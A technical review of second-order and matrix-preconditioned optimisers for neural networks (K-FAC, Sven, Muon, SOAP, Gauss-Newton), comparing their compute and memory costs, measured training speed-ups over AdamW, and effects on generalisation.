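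*Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) introduces an optimiser that reduces both costs. It gives each example a single row of M, the gradient of that example's loss, so M has B rows however many outputs there are. Each step is meant to lower every loss in the batch by the same fraction η with the smallest possible change in the weights. The optimiser discards small singular values of M instead of using damping.

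In most networks without batch normalisation or shared weights, Sven also avoids storing M. If a layer handles each example once, the gradient of its weights for example i is gᵢxᵢᵀ, where xᵢ is the layer's input and gᵢ the gradient at its output. The inner product of the gradients for examples i and j is then (gᵢ·gⱼ)(xᵢ·xⱼ), so Sven can compute MMᵀ from layer inputs and output gradients. Multiplying by Mᵀ at the end takes one more forward and backward pass, on a weighted sum of the losses. On small networks, a step took 2.5 to 3.1 times as long as an Adam step. Batch normalisation mixes the examples, so for ResNet18, with 11 million parameters and batches of 128, Sven had to store M. It then used 23 gigabytes and took 7.9 times as long as Adam. Processing M in pieces cut the memory to 6.9 gigabytes but raised the time to 8.7 times Adam's.

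Bright-Thonney and colleagues describe Sven as a natural-gradient method for networks with more parameters than examples. That holds exactly for regression with one output, where the change in each example's loss determines the change in its output. A classifier has several outputs per example, and the change in loss does not determine how each of them changes. The rows of M also depend on the training labels, so for a classifier MᵀM is proportional to the empirical Fisher.

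In the example-space formula, decoupled weight decay does not affect the solve, but an L2 penalty adds λθ to the gradient before the solve. Most of λθ usually lies outside the directions spanned by the batch's rows. The damped matrix equals δI in those outside directions, so the penalty shrinks the weights there by a fraction ηλ/δ per step. With δ = 0.001, that is a thousand times the decoupled rate, and without damping the step has no finite value.

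### Blocks, samples and old inverses

In Dangel and colleagues' measurements, computing K-FAC's factors took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as computing a gradient. The times were longer on ResNet-50 because convolutions need an extra rearrangement of the inputs. Inverting the factors added barely any time, and storing them raised peak memory by at most 10–20%. Applying the inverses to a vector took 0.1 to 0.2 times as long as computing a gradient. An optimiser that recomputed the factors every ten steps and applied the inverses at every step would therefore add, on average, about 0.25 to 0.45 times the time of a gradient computation to each step. These figures are for batches of 64 images or four sequences of 1,024 tokens, and for networks much narrower than current language models.

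At larger widths, people split each factor into g blocks along its diagonal and discard the rest. This divides the storage by g and the cost of inversion by g². Jukić and Titov used it to train Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters:

| Parameters | Blocks per factor | Precision | K-FAC memory used | Full 32-bit factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16 | 32-bit | 2.1 GB | 17.1 GB |
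| 8 billion | 16 | 32-bit | 10.9 GB | 87.3 GB |
| 14 billion | 32 | 16-bit | 5.7 GB | 183.5 GB |
| 32 billion | 32 | 16-bit | 18.3 GB | 585.2 GB |

The memory used includes the factors and their inverses, while the last column includes only the factors. At 8 billion parameters, splitting into 16 blocks divides the storage by 16 and keeping the inverses doubles it, so the figures differ by a factor of 8. At 32 billion, there are twice as many blocks and each number takes half the space, so they differ by a factor of 32. With the 8-billion model's settings, the 32-billion model would need 73 gigabytes. Most of the increase over the 8-billion model comes from the feed-forward layers, whose inner width rises from 12,288 to 25,600.

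Jukić and Titov also build the factors from only one token position in eight, and reuse the backward pass that computes the gradient. The factors therefore come from the training loss rather than from labels sampled from the model. Using sampled labels would require another backward pass, which takes about two-thirds of the arithmetic needed to compute a gradient.

At 8 billion parameters, their whole method took 10% longer than ordinary self-distillation and, excluding text generation, used 26% more arithmetic. Most of the extra arithmetic was a forward pass through the reference model. Their compute estimates imply that K-FAC itself added only about 4%. Text generation took most of the running time, so the 10% increase is weak evidence of how much the method would slow pretraining, which doesn't generate text.

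Using blocks also makes K-FAC lose some invariance. K-FAC normally compensates for any invertible map of a layer's inputs, but with blocks it does so only for maps that keep each block separate. Even renumbering the units, which does not affect Adam, can change the K-FAC step by putting different pairs of units in the same block.

Reusing each inverse for T steps cuts the average computation spent on inversion per step by a factor of T, but the preconditioner then describes earlier weights and gradients. Khona and colleagues traced spikes in SOAP's training loss at large batch sizes to this lag. The spikes disappeared when they updated the eigenvectors at every step and estimated the factors as KL-Shampoo does. Large batches usually come with higher learning rates, so the weights may move farther between refreshes. But each step also processes more tokens, so frequent refreshes add less computation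 per token.

### Comparison with AdamW, Muon and SOAP

The next table gives the memory each optimiser needs beyond the weights and gradients, in 32-bit numbers, for the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs. The last column gives the order of the matrix arithmetic, where s is the shorter side of the layer and l is the longer. The K-FAC entry excludes momentum.

| Optimiser | Numbers stored | Memory | Matrix arithmetic |
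|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2mn | 0.54 GB | None |
| Muon | mn | 0.27 GB | s²l per Newton-Schulz iteration |
| SOAP | 2mn + 2(m² + n²) | 2.82 GB | mn(m + n) per step, m³ + n³ per refresh |
| K-FAC | 2(m² + n²) | 2.28 GB | m² + n² per token used, mn(m + n) per step, m³ + n³ per refresh |
| K-FAC, 16 blocks | (m² + n²)/8 | 0.14 GB | As above, divided by 16, or by 256 for the refresh |

The amount of arithmetic in Muon and SOAP does not depend on the batch size, so its share of the total falls as batches grow. Five Newton-Schulz iterations on this layer take about 6 × 10¹² operations. That is 47% of the arithmetic needed to compute the layer's gradient on 32,768 tokens, but 1.5% on a million tokens.

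Khona and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 72 billion parameters, most of them in expert matrices of about 4,096 by 2,688. For matrices of that shape, SOAP stores 6.4 numbers per weight, AdamW two and Muon one. If every weight were in such a matrix, the 72-billion-parameter model would need about 1.8 terabytes of optimiser memory with SOAP, 0.58 with AdamW and 0.29 with Muon.

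Bright-Thonney and colleagues measured the whole training step on a GPT-2 model with 163 million parameters, using 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens and one A100 GPU. SOAP refreshed its preconditioner every ten steps.

| Optimiser | Time per step | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 776 ms | 25.0 GB |
| Muon | 793 ms | 24.7 GB |
| SOAP | 1,120 ms | 27.4 GB |
| Sven | 2,517 ms | 36.1 GB |

Muon took 2% longer than AdamW, and SOAP took 44% longer. The memory figures are close because much of the peak comes from activations, which every optimiser needs. Sven's overhead comes largely from the vocabulary. A sequence passes through the output layer 1,024 times, so its gradient there is no longer a single outer product. The code therefore builds a block of 39 million numbers for each sequence, and it builds many of these blocks more than once. Summing inner products over pairs of positions would avoid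 the blocks, but the researchers had switched that option off because it was slower on small models. Sven's validation loss was also worse than AdamW's, at 5.20 against 3.93, in a single run with little tuning. It had matched AdamW on a character-level model with 826,368 parameters.

On a cluster, the cost depends on how the weights are laid out across GPUs as well as on the arithmetic. AdamW treats each weight separately, so any GPU can update any part of a matrix, but Muon and SOAP need whole matrices. When a matrix is split between GPUs, Khona and colleagues' software can gather it on every GPU and repeat the calculation on each, which suits small layers, or divide the matrix products between the GPUs, which suits large ones. It can also let each GPU precondition only its own part, which avoids the communication but makes the update depend on how many GPUs hold the layer. When copies of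 a model train on different data, the software assigns whole layers to different GPUs, so that each GPU can compute the preconditioners for its layers without approximation.

### Quantum many-body calculations

Physicists regularly use nearly exact natural gradients to find the lowest-energy state of many interacting quantum particles. A network assigns an amplitude ψ(x) to each configuration x of the particles, and training lowers the average energy. The standard method, stochastic reconfiguration, preconditions the gradient with the covariance matrix of the derivatives of log|ψ|. For a real-valued ψ, the probability of a configuration is proportional to ψ², so the log-probability is 2 log|ψ| plus a constant. The covariance matrix is therefore a quarter of the Fisher matrix.

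These calculations suit example-space inversion because each configuration has one amplitude, so it needs only one row, or two if the amplitude is complex. The networks are also small compared with language models. With a million parameters and 10,000 sampled configurations, the full matrix would take 4 terabytes to store and about 10¹⁸ operations to invert. M takes 40 gigabytes, which several GPUs can share, and MMᵀ takes 0.4 gigabytes to store and about 10¹² operations to invert. The configurations come from the model's own distribution, so the Fisher average needs no separate sampling of labels. Physicists often need the energy to many digits, which can justify more computation per step.

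Other scientific problems have a similar structure, such as the modular bootstrap in theoretical physics, where Bright-Thonney and colleagues cite a recent use of Sven. In these problems, each row of M can represent a mathematical condition that a solution must satisfy, and the number of rows need not grow with a data set or a vocabulary.

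## Evidence on training speed

An optimiser with slower steps saves time only if it needs few enough of them to compensate. Researchers measure the saving in the steps, tokens or elapsed time needed to reach a target loss, and these measures can rank optimisers differently. For example, one optimiser might need 10,000 steps with batches of 1 million tokens, and another 4,000 steps with batches of 4 million. The second takes 60% fewer steps but processes 16 billion tokens instead of 10 billion. It finishes sooner only if there are enough spare GPUs to process the larger batches quickly.

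Elapsed time also depends on how long the optimiser's own computation takes. On GPT-2, Bright-Thonney and colleagues measured step times 2% longer than AdamW's for Muon and 44% longer for SOAP. If AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens as either optimiser at the same batch size, Muon would finish in 27% less time than AdamW, while SOAP would take 3% longer.

### Steps with the full Gauss-Newton matrix

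Abreu and colleagues measured how few steps training could take if each one used the whole Gauss-Newton matrix G. They trained LLaMA-style language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters. G is too large to store, so they found each step d by minimising an approximation to the loss:

1. Replace the network with its linear approximation around the current weights.
2. Expand the loss of this linear model to second order, which gives L + gᵀd + ½dᵀGd, where g is the gradient.
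3. Minimise over d. The slope g + Gd is zero at d = −G⁻¹g, which is the Gauss-Newton step.

Muon minimises the quadratic model over d. Each inner step needs only the model's slope, g + Gd, and Gd is computed from products with the network's derivatives, without forming G. A line search then scales d by five factors, from 1 down to ¼, and tests each scaled step on the real network.

The next table shows what the 150-million-parameter model needed to reach a loss of 3.25. The batches were so large that enlarging them further would have saved few or no steps. The token counts are steps multiplied by batch size.

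| Optimiser | Tokens per batch | Steps | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton, full | 240 million | 54 | 13 billion |
| Gauss-Newton, layer by layer | 120 million | 78 | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 240 million | 292 | 70 billion |
| Muon | 40 million | about 860 | 35 billion |

The full matrix needed 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. Abreu and colleagues kept most of that saving when they ignored all interactions between layers, so most of SOAP's disadvantage comes from how it approximates the curvature within each layer. The experiment does not show which simplification is responsible, because SOAP differs from the layerwise method in its Kronecker structure, its use of batch gradients and its square root. Replacing the second-order expansion of the loss with the exact loss on the linearised network made little difference, so the quadratic approximation to the loss is not what limits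 progress.

The 5.4-fold reduction in steps did not reduce computation. Each Gauss-Newton step uses a batch of 240 million tokens and contains about 1,800 inner Muon steps of about 131,000 tokens each. The 54 Gauss-Newton steps therefore contain about 99,000 inner steps, which run one after another. The implementation was also about 1.5 times slower than standard training. Abreu and colleagues treat ordinary Muon with the small inner batch as the upper limit on what their method can achieve. The runs in the table took 2 to 3 days for Muon and 15 to 30 days for SOAP and both Gauss-Newton methods.

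The advantage also depends on very large batches. When every optimiser trained on 3 billion tokens, SOAP and Gauss-Newton reached similar losses with batches of up to 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW ended above 4.4. AdamW reached 3.4 with batches of 1.2 million tokens.

### Batch size and gradient noise

Dang and colleagues found that batch size also changes the ranking of practical optimisers. They trained a small language model on about 1.7 billion tokens at four batch sizes, from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, so the number of updates fell from about 13,000 to about 800 as batch size increased. At each batch size they retuned Adam, Lion, Muon, Shampoo and a version of SOAP that estimates its matrices as KL-Shampoo does.

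SOAP had the lowest loss at 128,000, 512,000 and 1 million tokens per batch, by up to 0.012. At 2 million it came third, with a loss 0.021 higher than Shampoo's. Muon's loss was 0.0035 lower than Shampoo's at 512,000 tokens but 0.0037 higher at 2 million. The best optimiser at one batch size may therefore not be the best at another, even with thorough tuning.

Their explanation is based on a trade-off in preconditioning. Dividing the gradient by the curvature enlarges steps in flat directions, which removes the initial error there faster but amplifies the gradient noise by the same factor. Larger batches reduce the noise and leave fewer steps to remove the error, so they favour stronger preconditioning.

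A small example shows the reversal. Let the loss be ½(w₁² + 0.01w₂²), with both weights starting at 1. The gradient for w₁ is exact, and the gradient for w₂ has noise of variance 0.005 when it comes from a single example. Newton's method divides each gradient entry by its curvature, so it multiplies the w₂ entry by 100. With a budget of 100 examples and the best constant learning rate in each case, the expected final losses are:

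| Method | 100 steps of one example | One step of 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0018 | 0.0049 |
| Newton's method | 0.0048 | 0.0025 |

With one example per step, the best learning rate is about 1 for SGD and 0.033 for Newton's method. At these rates, Newton's method multiplies the noise in w₂ by 3.3 at each step, while SGD leaves it unchanged. A lower rate for Newton's method would reduce this noise but leave too much error in w₁ after 100 steps. With a single large batch, averaging removes most of the noise, and SGD cannot move w₂ far in one step. Dang and colleagues proved that such reversals exist for every sufficiently large budget of examples, even with the best learning rate and momentum for each method.

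The theorem compares SGD with Newton's method, so it explains why rankings can reverse but not why Shampoo in particular overtakes SOAP. Dang and colleagues note that the original SOAP paper found the opposite trend, with SOAP's lead over Shampoo growing as the batch size increased from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. That paper used a different model and the original version of SOAP.

They also tested whether directions in a real language model respond differently to batch size. Partway through training with Muon, they raised the batch size from 128,000 to 2 million tokens and the learning rate fourfold, which increased the loss relative to continuing with small batches. Keeping the small-batch updates in only the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions removed between 35% and 59.5% of this increase over the next 8% of training. Keeping them in 768 random directions changed the increase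 by at most 3%. The benefit disappeared late in training, when the learning rate was falling. These results support the claim that a few directions respond very differently to batch size, but the experiment tested a rule for scaling Muon's learning rate and did not test the ranking of optimisers.

### Elapsed time: the AlgoPerf competition

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times how long a training algorithm takes to reach a target result on fixed hardware, over several tasks. A preconditioner that needs more computation per step therefore scores better only if it reduces total training time, not just the number of steps. In the AlgoPerf competition, Shampoo won the category that allowed tuning for each task. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), an analysis of the competition, reports that Shampoo was 28% faster than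 its baseline. The winner of the category without such tuning was 8% faster than its baseline.

This is good evidence that a matrix preconditioner can save time in practice, though not on every task. Five submissions were each the fastest on at least one of the eight main tasks. According to the analysis, a complete training algorithm must specify how to choose its settings, including its regularisation. By that standard, AdamW with λ = 0.1 and AdamW with a tuned λ are different entries.

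### Retuned comparisons on language models

Papers on new optimisers often claim a twofold speed-up over AdamW. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) repeats one such claim for Muon, and notes that developers used it to train the large models Kimi-K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Small errors in tuning can produce gains of this size. If the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, an estimate at the low end of published values, a twofold speed-up corresponds to a loss only 3.4% lower, a 1.4-fold speed-up to one 1.7% lower, and a 1.1-fold speed-up to one 0.5% lower.

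Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the usual baseline was weak. Tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. They then tuned eleven optimisers one setting at a time, for models of 130 to 520 million parameters, and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. The best decay strength λ ranged from about 0.1 for AdamW to 0.6 for Lion, so using the same λ for every optimiser would have made the comparison unfair.

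One study measured each optimiser's speedup as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the optimiser used. It estimated AdamW's requirement from a curve fitted to its loss at several data budgets. No optimiser had a speedup above 1.4. Muon, SOAP and the other matrix methods reached about 1.3 in models below 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion. After training on 193 billion tokens, models of the larger size had an average accuracy on ten benchmarks of 66.98% with Muon and 67.15% with AdamW. The study's fitted curves predict that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with about 20 tokens per parameter.

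*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which covers models of up to 720 million parameters, ranks Muon below two refinements of Adam. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with their own results to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while most of the benchmark's tuning used batches of at most 100,000. This explanation fits the argument about noise.

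### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, found no such decline. They tuned Muon, SOAP, Shampoo and AdamW on a model with 190 million parameters and used scaling rules to set the learning rate and decay for larger ones. The learning rate followed muP, and the fraction by which decay shrinks the weights at each step fell in proportion to 1/width. All three matrix methods stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and decay constant instead, the advantage quickly disappeared. They also tried halving and doubling the settings of the larger models, and no optimiser improved.

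Weight decay may explain part of the conflict. Under muP, AdamW's learning rate η falls as 1/width in the hidden layers, so with a constant λ the decay per step, ηλ, also falls as 1/width, as it should. Muon's learning rate for a square matrix doesn't change with width, so λ has to fall instead. Wen, Hall and colleagues kept Muon's λ fixed because they judged that only its learning rate needed adjusting as models grew. They based that judgement on widths between 512 and 1,024, but the 1.2-billion-parameter model had a width of 1,536. They confirmed the extrapolated settings for AdamW with a full sweep, so Muon's may have been further from their best values.

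In the later paper by Wen and colleagues, HyperBall, which fixes the weight norms, also raised Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters. Two different ways of controlling weight size therefore restored much of Muon's advantage, which suggests that the decline comes largely from how people scale weight decay.

Above 1.4 billion parameters, the evidence is thinner because full retuning is too expensive. Khona and colleagues trained models of 30 and 72 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. However, they matched the two optimizers' average update size instead of tuning each one, and their batches started at 25 million tokens, where AdamW does relatively badly. In the 72-billion-parameter comparison, they also gave Muon twice AdamW's batch size and gradually increased the batch size only for Muon. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026)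 reports that Muon's advantage per step stayed stable in image-generation models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Parameters | Measure | Muon's advantage over AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Hall and colleagues | 0.13 to 1.2 billion | Tokens to equal loss | Up to 1.4-fold, falling to 1.1-fold |
| Qiu, Chen and colleagues | 0.19 to 1.4 billion | Arithmetic to equal loss, without the optimiser's own | About 1.4-fold throughout |
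| *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* | 1.3 to 15 billion | Loss at equal steps | Stable |
| Khona and colleagues | 30 to 72 billion | Loss at equal tokens | Lower loss, no factor given |

Under common practice, the speed advantage shrinks as models grow, but it need not shrink in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The larger runs contradict the prediction that it vanishes by about 7 billion parameters, at least with large batches, but they don't show whether it is still 1.4-fold.

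The measures in this table all exclude the time the optimiser itself takes. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two small image classifiers. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs on equal data. With equal training time, Muon did better on images but AdamW did better on language, where Muon's reference code took over half of the training time, compared with 2% in the GPT-2 timings. The result at equal time therefore depends heavily on the implementation and batch size. In the diffusion study, too, the saving in steps did not translate directly into a saving in time. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested many optimisers on language models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and on image classification. Matrix methods transferred most reliably between tasks and architectures, but with substantial overhead per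 step, and no optimiser was best on every measure.

A speed-up in pretraining may also fail to carry over to the finished model. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that, with enough pretraining data, models trained with AdamW were better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models.

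### How much of the gain comes from invariance?

Invariance to parameterisation can explain only a limited part of these gains, because the fast optimisers have little of it. The only invariance that Muon and SOAP have and AdamW lacks is to rotations of a layer's inputs and outputs.

Comparing SOAP with AdamW comes close to a direct test of the choice of axes. Khona and colleagues point out that SOAP becomes AdamW if its eigenvector matrices are the identity, so the two methods apply the same rule to each entry but in different coordinates. After careful tuning, SOAP was 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. But SOAP derives its axes from the gradients, so the speedup could come from using good axes rather than from not depending on the original ones.

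Eschenhagen and colleagues found that full-matrix Adam trained worse than Shampoo, which favours the first explanation. Full-matrix Adam is invariant to every rotation of a layer's flattened weights, whereas Shampoo is not invariant to rotations that mix rows with columns, so greater invariance did not bring faster training in this comparison.

Other experiments change the parameterisation and keep the optimiser. In Qiu, Chen and colleagues' width experiments, the standard and muP versions start from the same weights and differ only in each layer's learning rate and ε. With Muon, scaling both the learning rate and the decay as 1/width, which suits AdamW, cut the speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters from about 1.4 to below 1.1. The scaling rule therefore mattered about as much as the choice of optimiser. These experiments don't test invariance alone, because muP also accounts for more weights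 acting together in wider layers, which no change of coordinates would alter.

Some invariance simplifies these learning-rate rules. For Shampoo with exponent −e on each side and no blocks, the muP learning rate is proportional to (outputs/inputs)^(1−2e). This is a square root at e = 1/4, but at e = 1/2 the learning rate no longer depends on the layer's shape. That is consistent with the earlier result that only the e = 1/2 version compensates for rescaling a whole weight matrix.

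*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) separates the size of each weight vector from its direction and keeps Muon as the base optimiser. To reach a target loss, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon alone and 2.01 times as much as Muon with the separation. The separation therefore reduced Muon's compute by 23%. As with HyperBall, the cause may be better control of how far the weights turn at each step.

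Invariance helps most clearly when the coordinates are badly scaled, as in Veprikov and colleagues' test with randomly rescaled inputs. Standard language models already have normalisation layers and initial weights chosen to suit Adam, so there may be little bad scaling left to correct. Sven, which is closer to an exact natural gradient than Muon or SOAP, performed only about as well as Adam, Muon and K-FAC on Bright-Thonney and colleagues' small tasks.

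No experiment has yet measured how much of the 1.1-fold to 1.4-fold gain comes from invariance. Wen, Hall and colleagues did not include K-FAC, which preserves far more invariance before damping, among the eleven optimisers they tuned. A direct test would apply a fixed rotation or an uneven stretch to every layer of a language model without changing the model's starting function, and retune AdamW, SOAP, Muon and K-FAC before and after. If AdamW fell further behind only after the change, the standard coordinates would already suit it, and invariance would explain little of the gap in ordinary training.

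## Evidence on generalisation

Two models with the same training loss can perform differently on new data, because many settings of the weights may fit the same examples. In linear regression, we can calculate which of these settings each optimiser reaches.

### One example, two weights

A model with output θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ is trained on one example, x = (2, 1), with target 5. Every pair of weights on the line 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 gives zero training loss.

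The gradient of the squared error is always a multiple of x, so gradient descent from zero moves only along the direction (2, 1). It reaches the line of solutions at θ = (2, 1), the solution with the smallest Euclidean length. With a fixed preconditioner C, every step is instead a multiple of C⁻¹x. If C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, then C⁻¹x = (0.5, 1) and training ends at (1.25, 2.5). This solution has the smallest θᵀCθ, which is the squared length when C is the metric. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (Amari, Ba and colleagues, 2020) gives the same result for linear regression with any fixed positive-definite preconditioner.

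Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated in new data and have mean squares 4 and 1. With noise of variance 1, C is the Fisher matrix for the whole population of inputs, and the second run is natural gradient descent. The table gives the expected squared error on new data, excluding the noise.

| True weights | Gradient descent | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | 4.5 |
| (1, 3) | 8 | 0.5 |
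| (0, 5) | 32 | 12.5 |

All three rows agree with the training example, so the data cannot tell us which optimiser will do better.

If the Fisher matrix is computed from the training example alone, it is F = xxᵀ, and with damping δ the step direction is (F + δI)⁻¹x = x/(5 + δ). This is a multiple of x, so training ends at (2, 1), as with gradient descent. Amari and colleagues show that in linear regression the training-set Fisher matrix changes the path but not the end point. Only the population Fisher matrix, which they estimate from extra unlabelled inputs, leads to a different solution from gradient descent.

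These end points assume that training starts from zero. A very small amount of weight decay removes the dependence on the starting point. Training then ends close to (2, 1) under an L2 penalty, whatever the preconditioner, and close to (1.25, 2.5) under decoupled decay with the fixed C.

### When preconditioning helps

Amari and colleagues calculate the error on new data for large regressions with more weights than examples. They split this error into variance, which comes from noise in the training labels, and bias, which would remain without that noise.

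The natural gradient with the population Fisher matrix has the lowest variance in a broad class of preconditioners. With noise variance σ² and γ weights per example, this minimum is σ²/(γ − 1). The best preconditioner for bias depends on the true weights. If they have similar typical sizes in every direction, plain gradient descent has the lowest bias. If they are large mainly where the inputs vary least, the natural gradient has lower bias. Krogh and Hertz's formula for the best weight decay rests on a similar assumption about typical sizes, so choosing a metric, like choosing the decay, involves an assumption about the true weights.

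When the model cannot represent the true function, the part it misses acts much like label noise and favours the natural gradient. At some noise levels, preconditioning with a damped Fisher matrix or a fractional power of the Fisher matrix generalises better than either gradient descent or the natural gradient. Early stopping also reduces variance, so gradient descent stopped early can generalise better even when the natural gradient would do so after full training.

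Amari and colleagues tested these predictions on small networks. To compare the methods at nearly equal training error, they recorded the test error once the training error had fallen below 0.2% of its initial value. In one experiment, a network with 80 hidden units learned to copy another network's outputs on 1,024 images, and the Fisher matrix was estimated from 100,000 unlabelled inputs. Adding noise to the labels hurt gradient descent more than the natural gradient. The natural gradient also overtook gradient descent when the copied network was deeper and had been trained for long enough. With fewer unlabelled inputs, the natural gradient performed more like gradient descent.

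### Losing a useful parameterisation

Gradient descent on a product of factors can favour sparse solutions even without weight decay. *Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) starts from an earlier result on classifiers whose weights are each a product of L factors. When the classes are separable, gradient descent tends towards the separating classifier that is smallest under a measure based on |w|^(2/L). Weight decay on the L factors produces a penalty on w with the same exponent. In the limit of small steps, the natural gradient follows the same path in w whatever the number of factors, so it does not share this preference for sparse solutions.

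One experiment used a task with 1,000 inputs, of which only 20 mattered. With fewer examples than inputs, gradient descent reached up to 90% accuracy when each weight was written as a product of two or three factors, while the natural gradient with the training-set Fisher matrix performed at chance. Using the population Fisher matrix improved the natural gradient's accuracy, but not to the level of gradient descent. The chance-level result is worse than the paper's theory suggests, because training with the pseudoinverse of the training-set Fisher matrix should approach the direction of the least-squares fit to the labels, which would classify roughly two-thirds of new points correctly given 500 examples. Numerical error or too few training steps may have contributed to the discrepancy.

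A second task was to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. If the matrix is written as a product of two others, a gradient step for one observed entry also changes other entries in its row and column. The natural gradient changes only the observed entries, so it cannot fill in the missing ones. Kerekes and colleagues chose both tasks because gradient descent has a known bias that helps on them, and they do not conclude that the natural gradient generalises badly in general.

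### The whitening argument

Whitening is a linear transformation that makes input features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. In *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) argue that whitening can discard information a network needs to generalise.

Let the columns of X be the training inputs and Z = WX the signals in the first layer. A gradient step changes W by −η(∂L/∂Z)Xᵀ, and therefore changes Z by

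−η(∂L/∂Z)XᵀX.

The inputs affect this change only through K = XᵀX, which contains the inner product of every pair of examples. The proof requires a fully connected first layer whose random starting weights have no preferred direction. If there are no more examples than input features, and the whitening uses the test inputs as well, K becomes the identity. Every example is then equally unlike every other, and the network cannot generalise at all. If the whitening uses only the training inputs, the network keeps some ability to interpolate.

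The loss of information is smaller when examples outnumber features. For n examples with d features, the count of numbers that can influence predictions falls from nd − (d² − d)/2 to (n − d)d. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, the drop is about 3%. But the count is a poor guide to how useful the lost numbers were. On CIFAR-10, Wadia and colleagues still found a 20% performance gap in fully connected networks when examples outnumbered features by about ten to one.

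The argument extends to optimisers because, in linear least squares, Newton's method makes the same predictions as gradient descent on whitened data. When the regression has a unique minimum, both methods converge to it and differ only in the path they take. If two directions have input variances of 1 and 0.01, then by time t = 5 gradient descent has learned 99% of the first weight and 5% of the second, while Newton's method has learned 99% of both. Stopping early therefore protects gradient descent from noise in the weak direction, as an L2 penalty does, but it also suppresses any real effect there.

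In a small convolutional network, Gauss-Newton steps without damping gave a lower training loss than gradient descent but a higher test loss. With damping, Gauss-Newton needed fewer steps than gradient descent at every damping setting, and at intermediate settings it also had a lower test loss. Objections to second-order steps therefore apply mainly to undamped ones.

Later work supports both sides. *Exact, Tractable Gauss-Newton Optimization in Deep Reversible Architectures Reveal Poor Generalization* tests undamped Gauss-Newton steps in networks of up to 147 million weights. On a fixed set of 1,024 images, these steps reduced the training loss much faster than Adam. With batches of 1,024 from the full data sets, each step overfitted its own batch, and Adam reached lower training and test losses. Because Adam's training loss was lower too, the result reflects poor optimisation as much as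 poor generalisation.

*On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Wadia and colleagues for a two-layer network whose target depends on one direction in the inputs. Uneven input variances distort the direction learned in the first gradient step, even with unlimited data. If half the input coordinates have variance 1 and half have variance 0.01, the correlation between the learned and true directions is 0.71. Preconditioning with K-FAC's input matrix corrects the distortion.

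The two papers differ over where the signal lies. Wadia and colleagues argue that whitening does harm when high-variance directions carry the signal and low-variance ones carry noise. Zhang, Moniri and colleagues assume that the true direction is unrelated to the input variances. They also show that whitening the data is a poor substitute for K-FAC if the model will move to a new task, because it builds the variances of the training inputs into the learned features, which then fail to match a task whose inputs have different variances.

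### Flat and sharp minima

A common explanation of good generalisation is that training has found a flat minimum, around which the loss rises slowly. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that the usual measures of flatness depend on the parameterisation.

Suppose a network computes abx and has loss ½(ab − 6)². At any minimum, the largest curvature is a² + b². This is 13 at (2, 3), 37 at (1, 6) and about 3,600 at (0.1, 60), although all three settings give the same function. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make a minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp in this way. In this example, this curvature equals the squared length of the weights, so weight decay moves towards the flattest of the equivalent settings without changing the function.

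A change of coordinates can also change which of two minima is sharper. If one coin landed heads in 90% of its tosses and another in 50%, the first coin's minimum is sharper in the probability p, where the curvatures are 11.1 and 4, but flatter in the log-odds, where they are 0.09 and 0.25.

*A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is one of several attempts to remove this dependence. One simple method is to multiply each parameter's curvature by the square of that parameter, which removes the effect of rescaling. In the example, this product for the factor a is a²b² = 36 at every minimum. When a network fits every training example exactly under squared error, the sum of these products is a diagonal version of the squared Fisher-Rao norm, so it measures the size of the function as well as the shape of the loss. Like that norm, the sum still depends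 on the choice of origin in parameter space.

Dividing the curvature by the Fisher metric makes the result invariant to all smooth changes of coordinates at a minimum. But it can also remove all the information, because the two are equal at the minimum for either coin, so their ratio is always 1.

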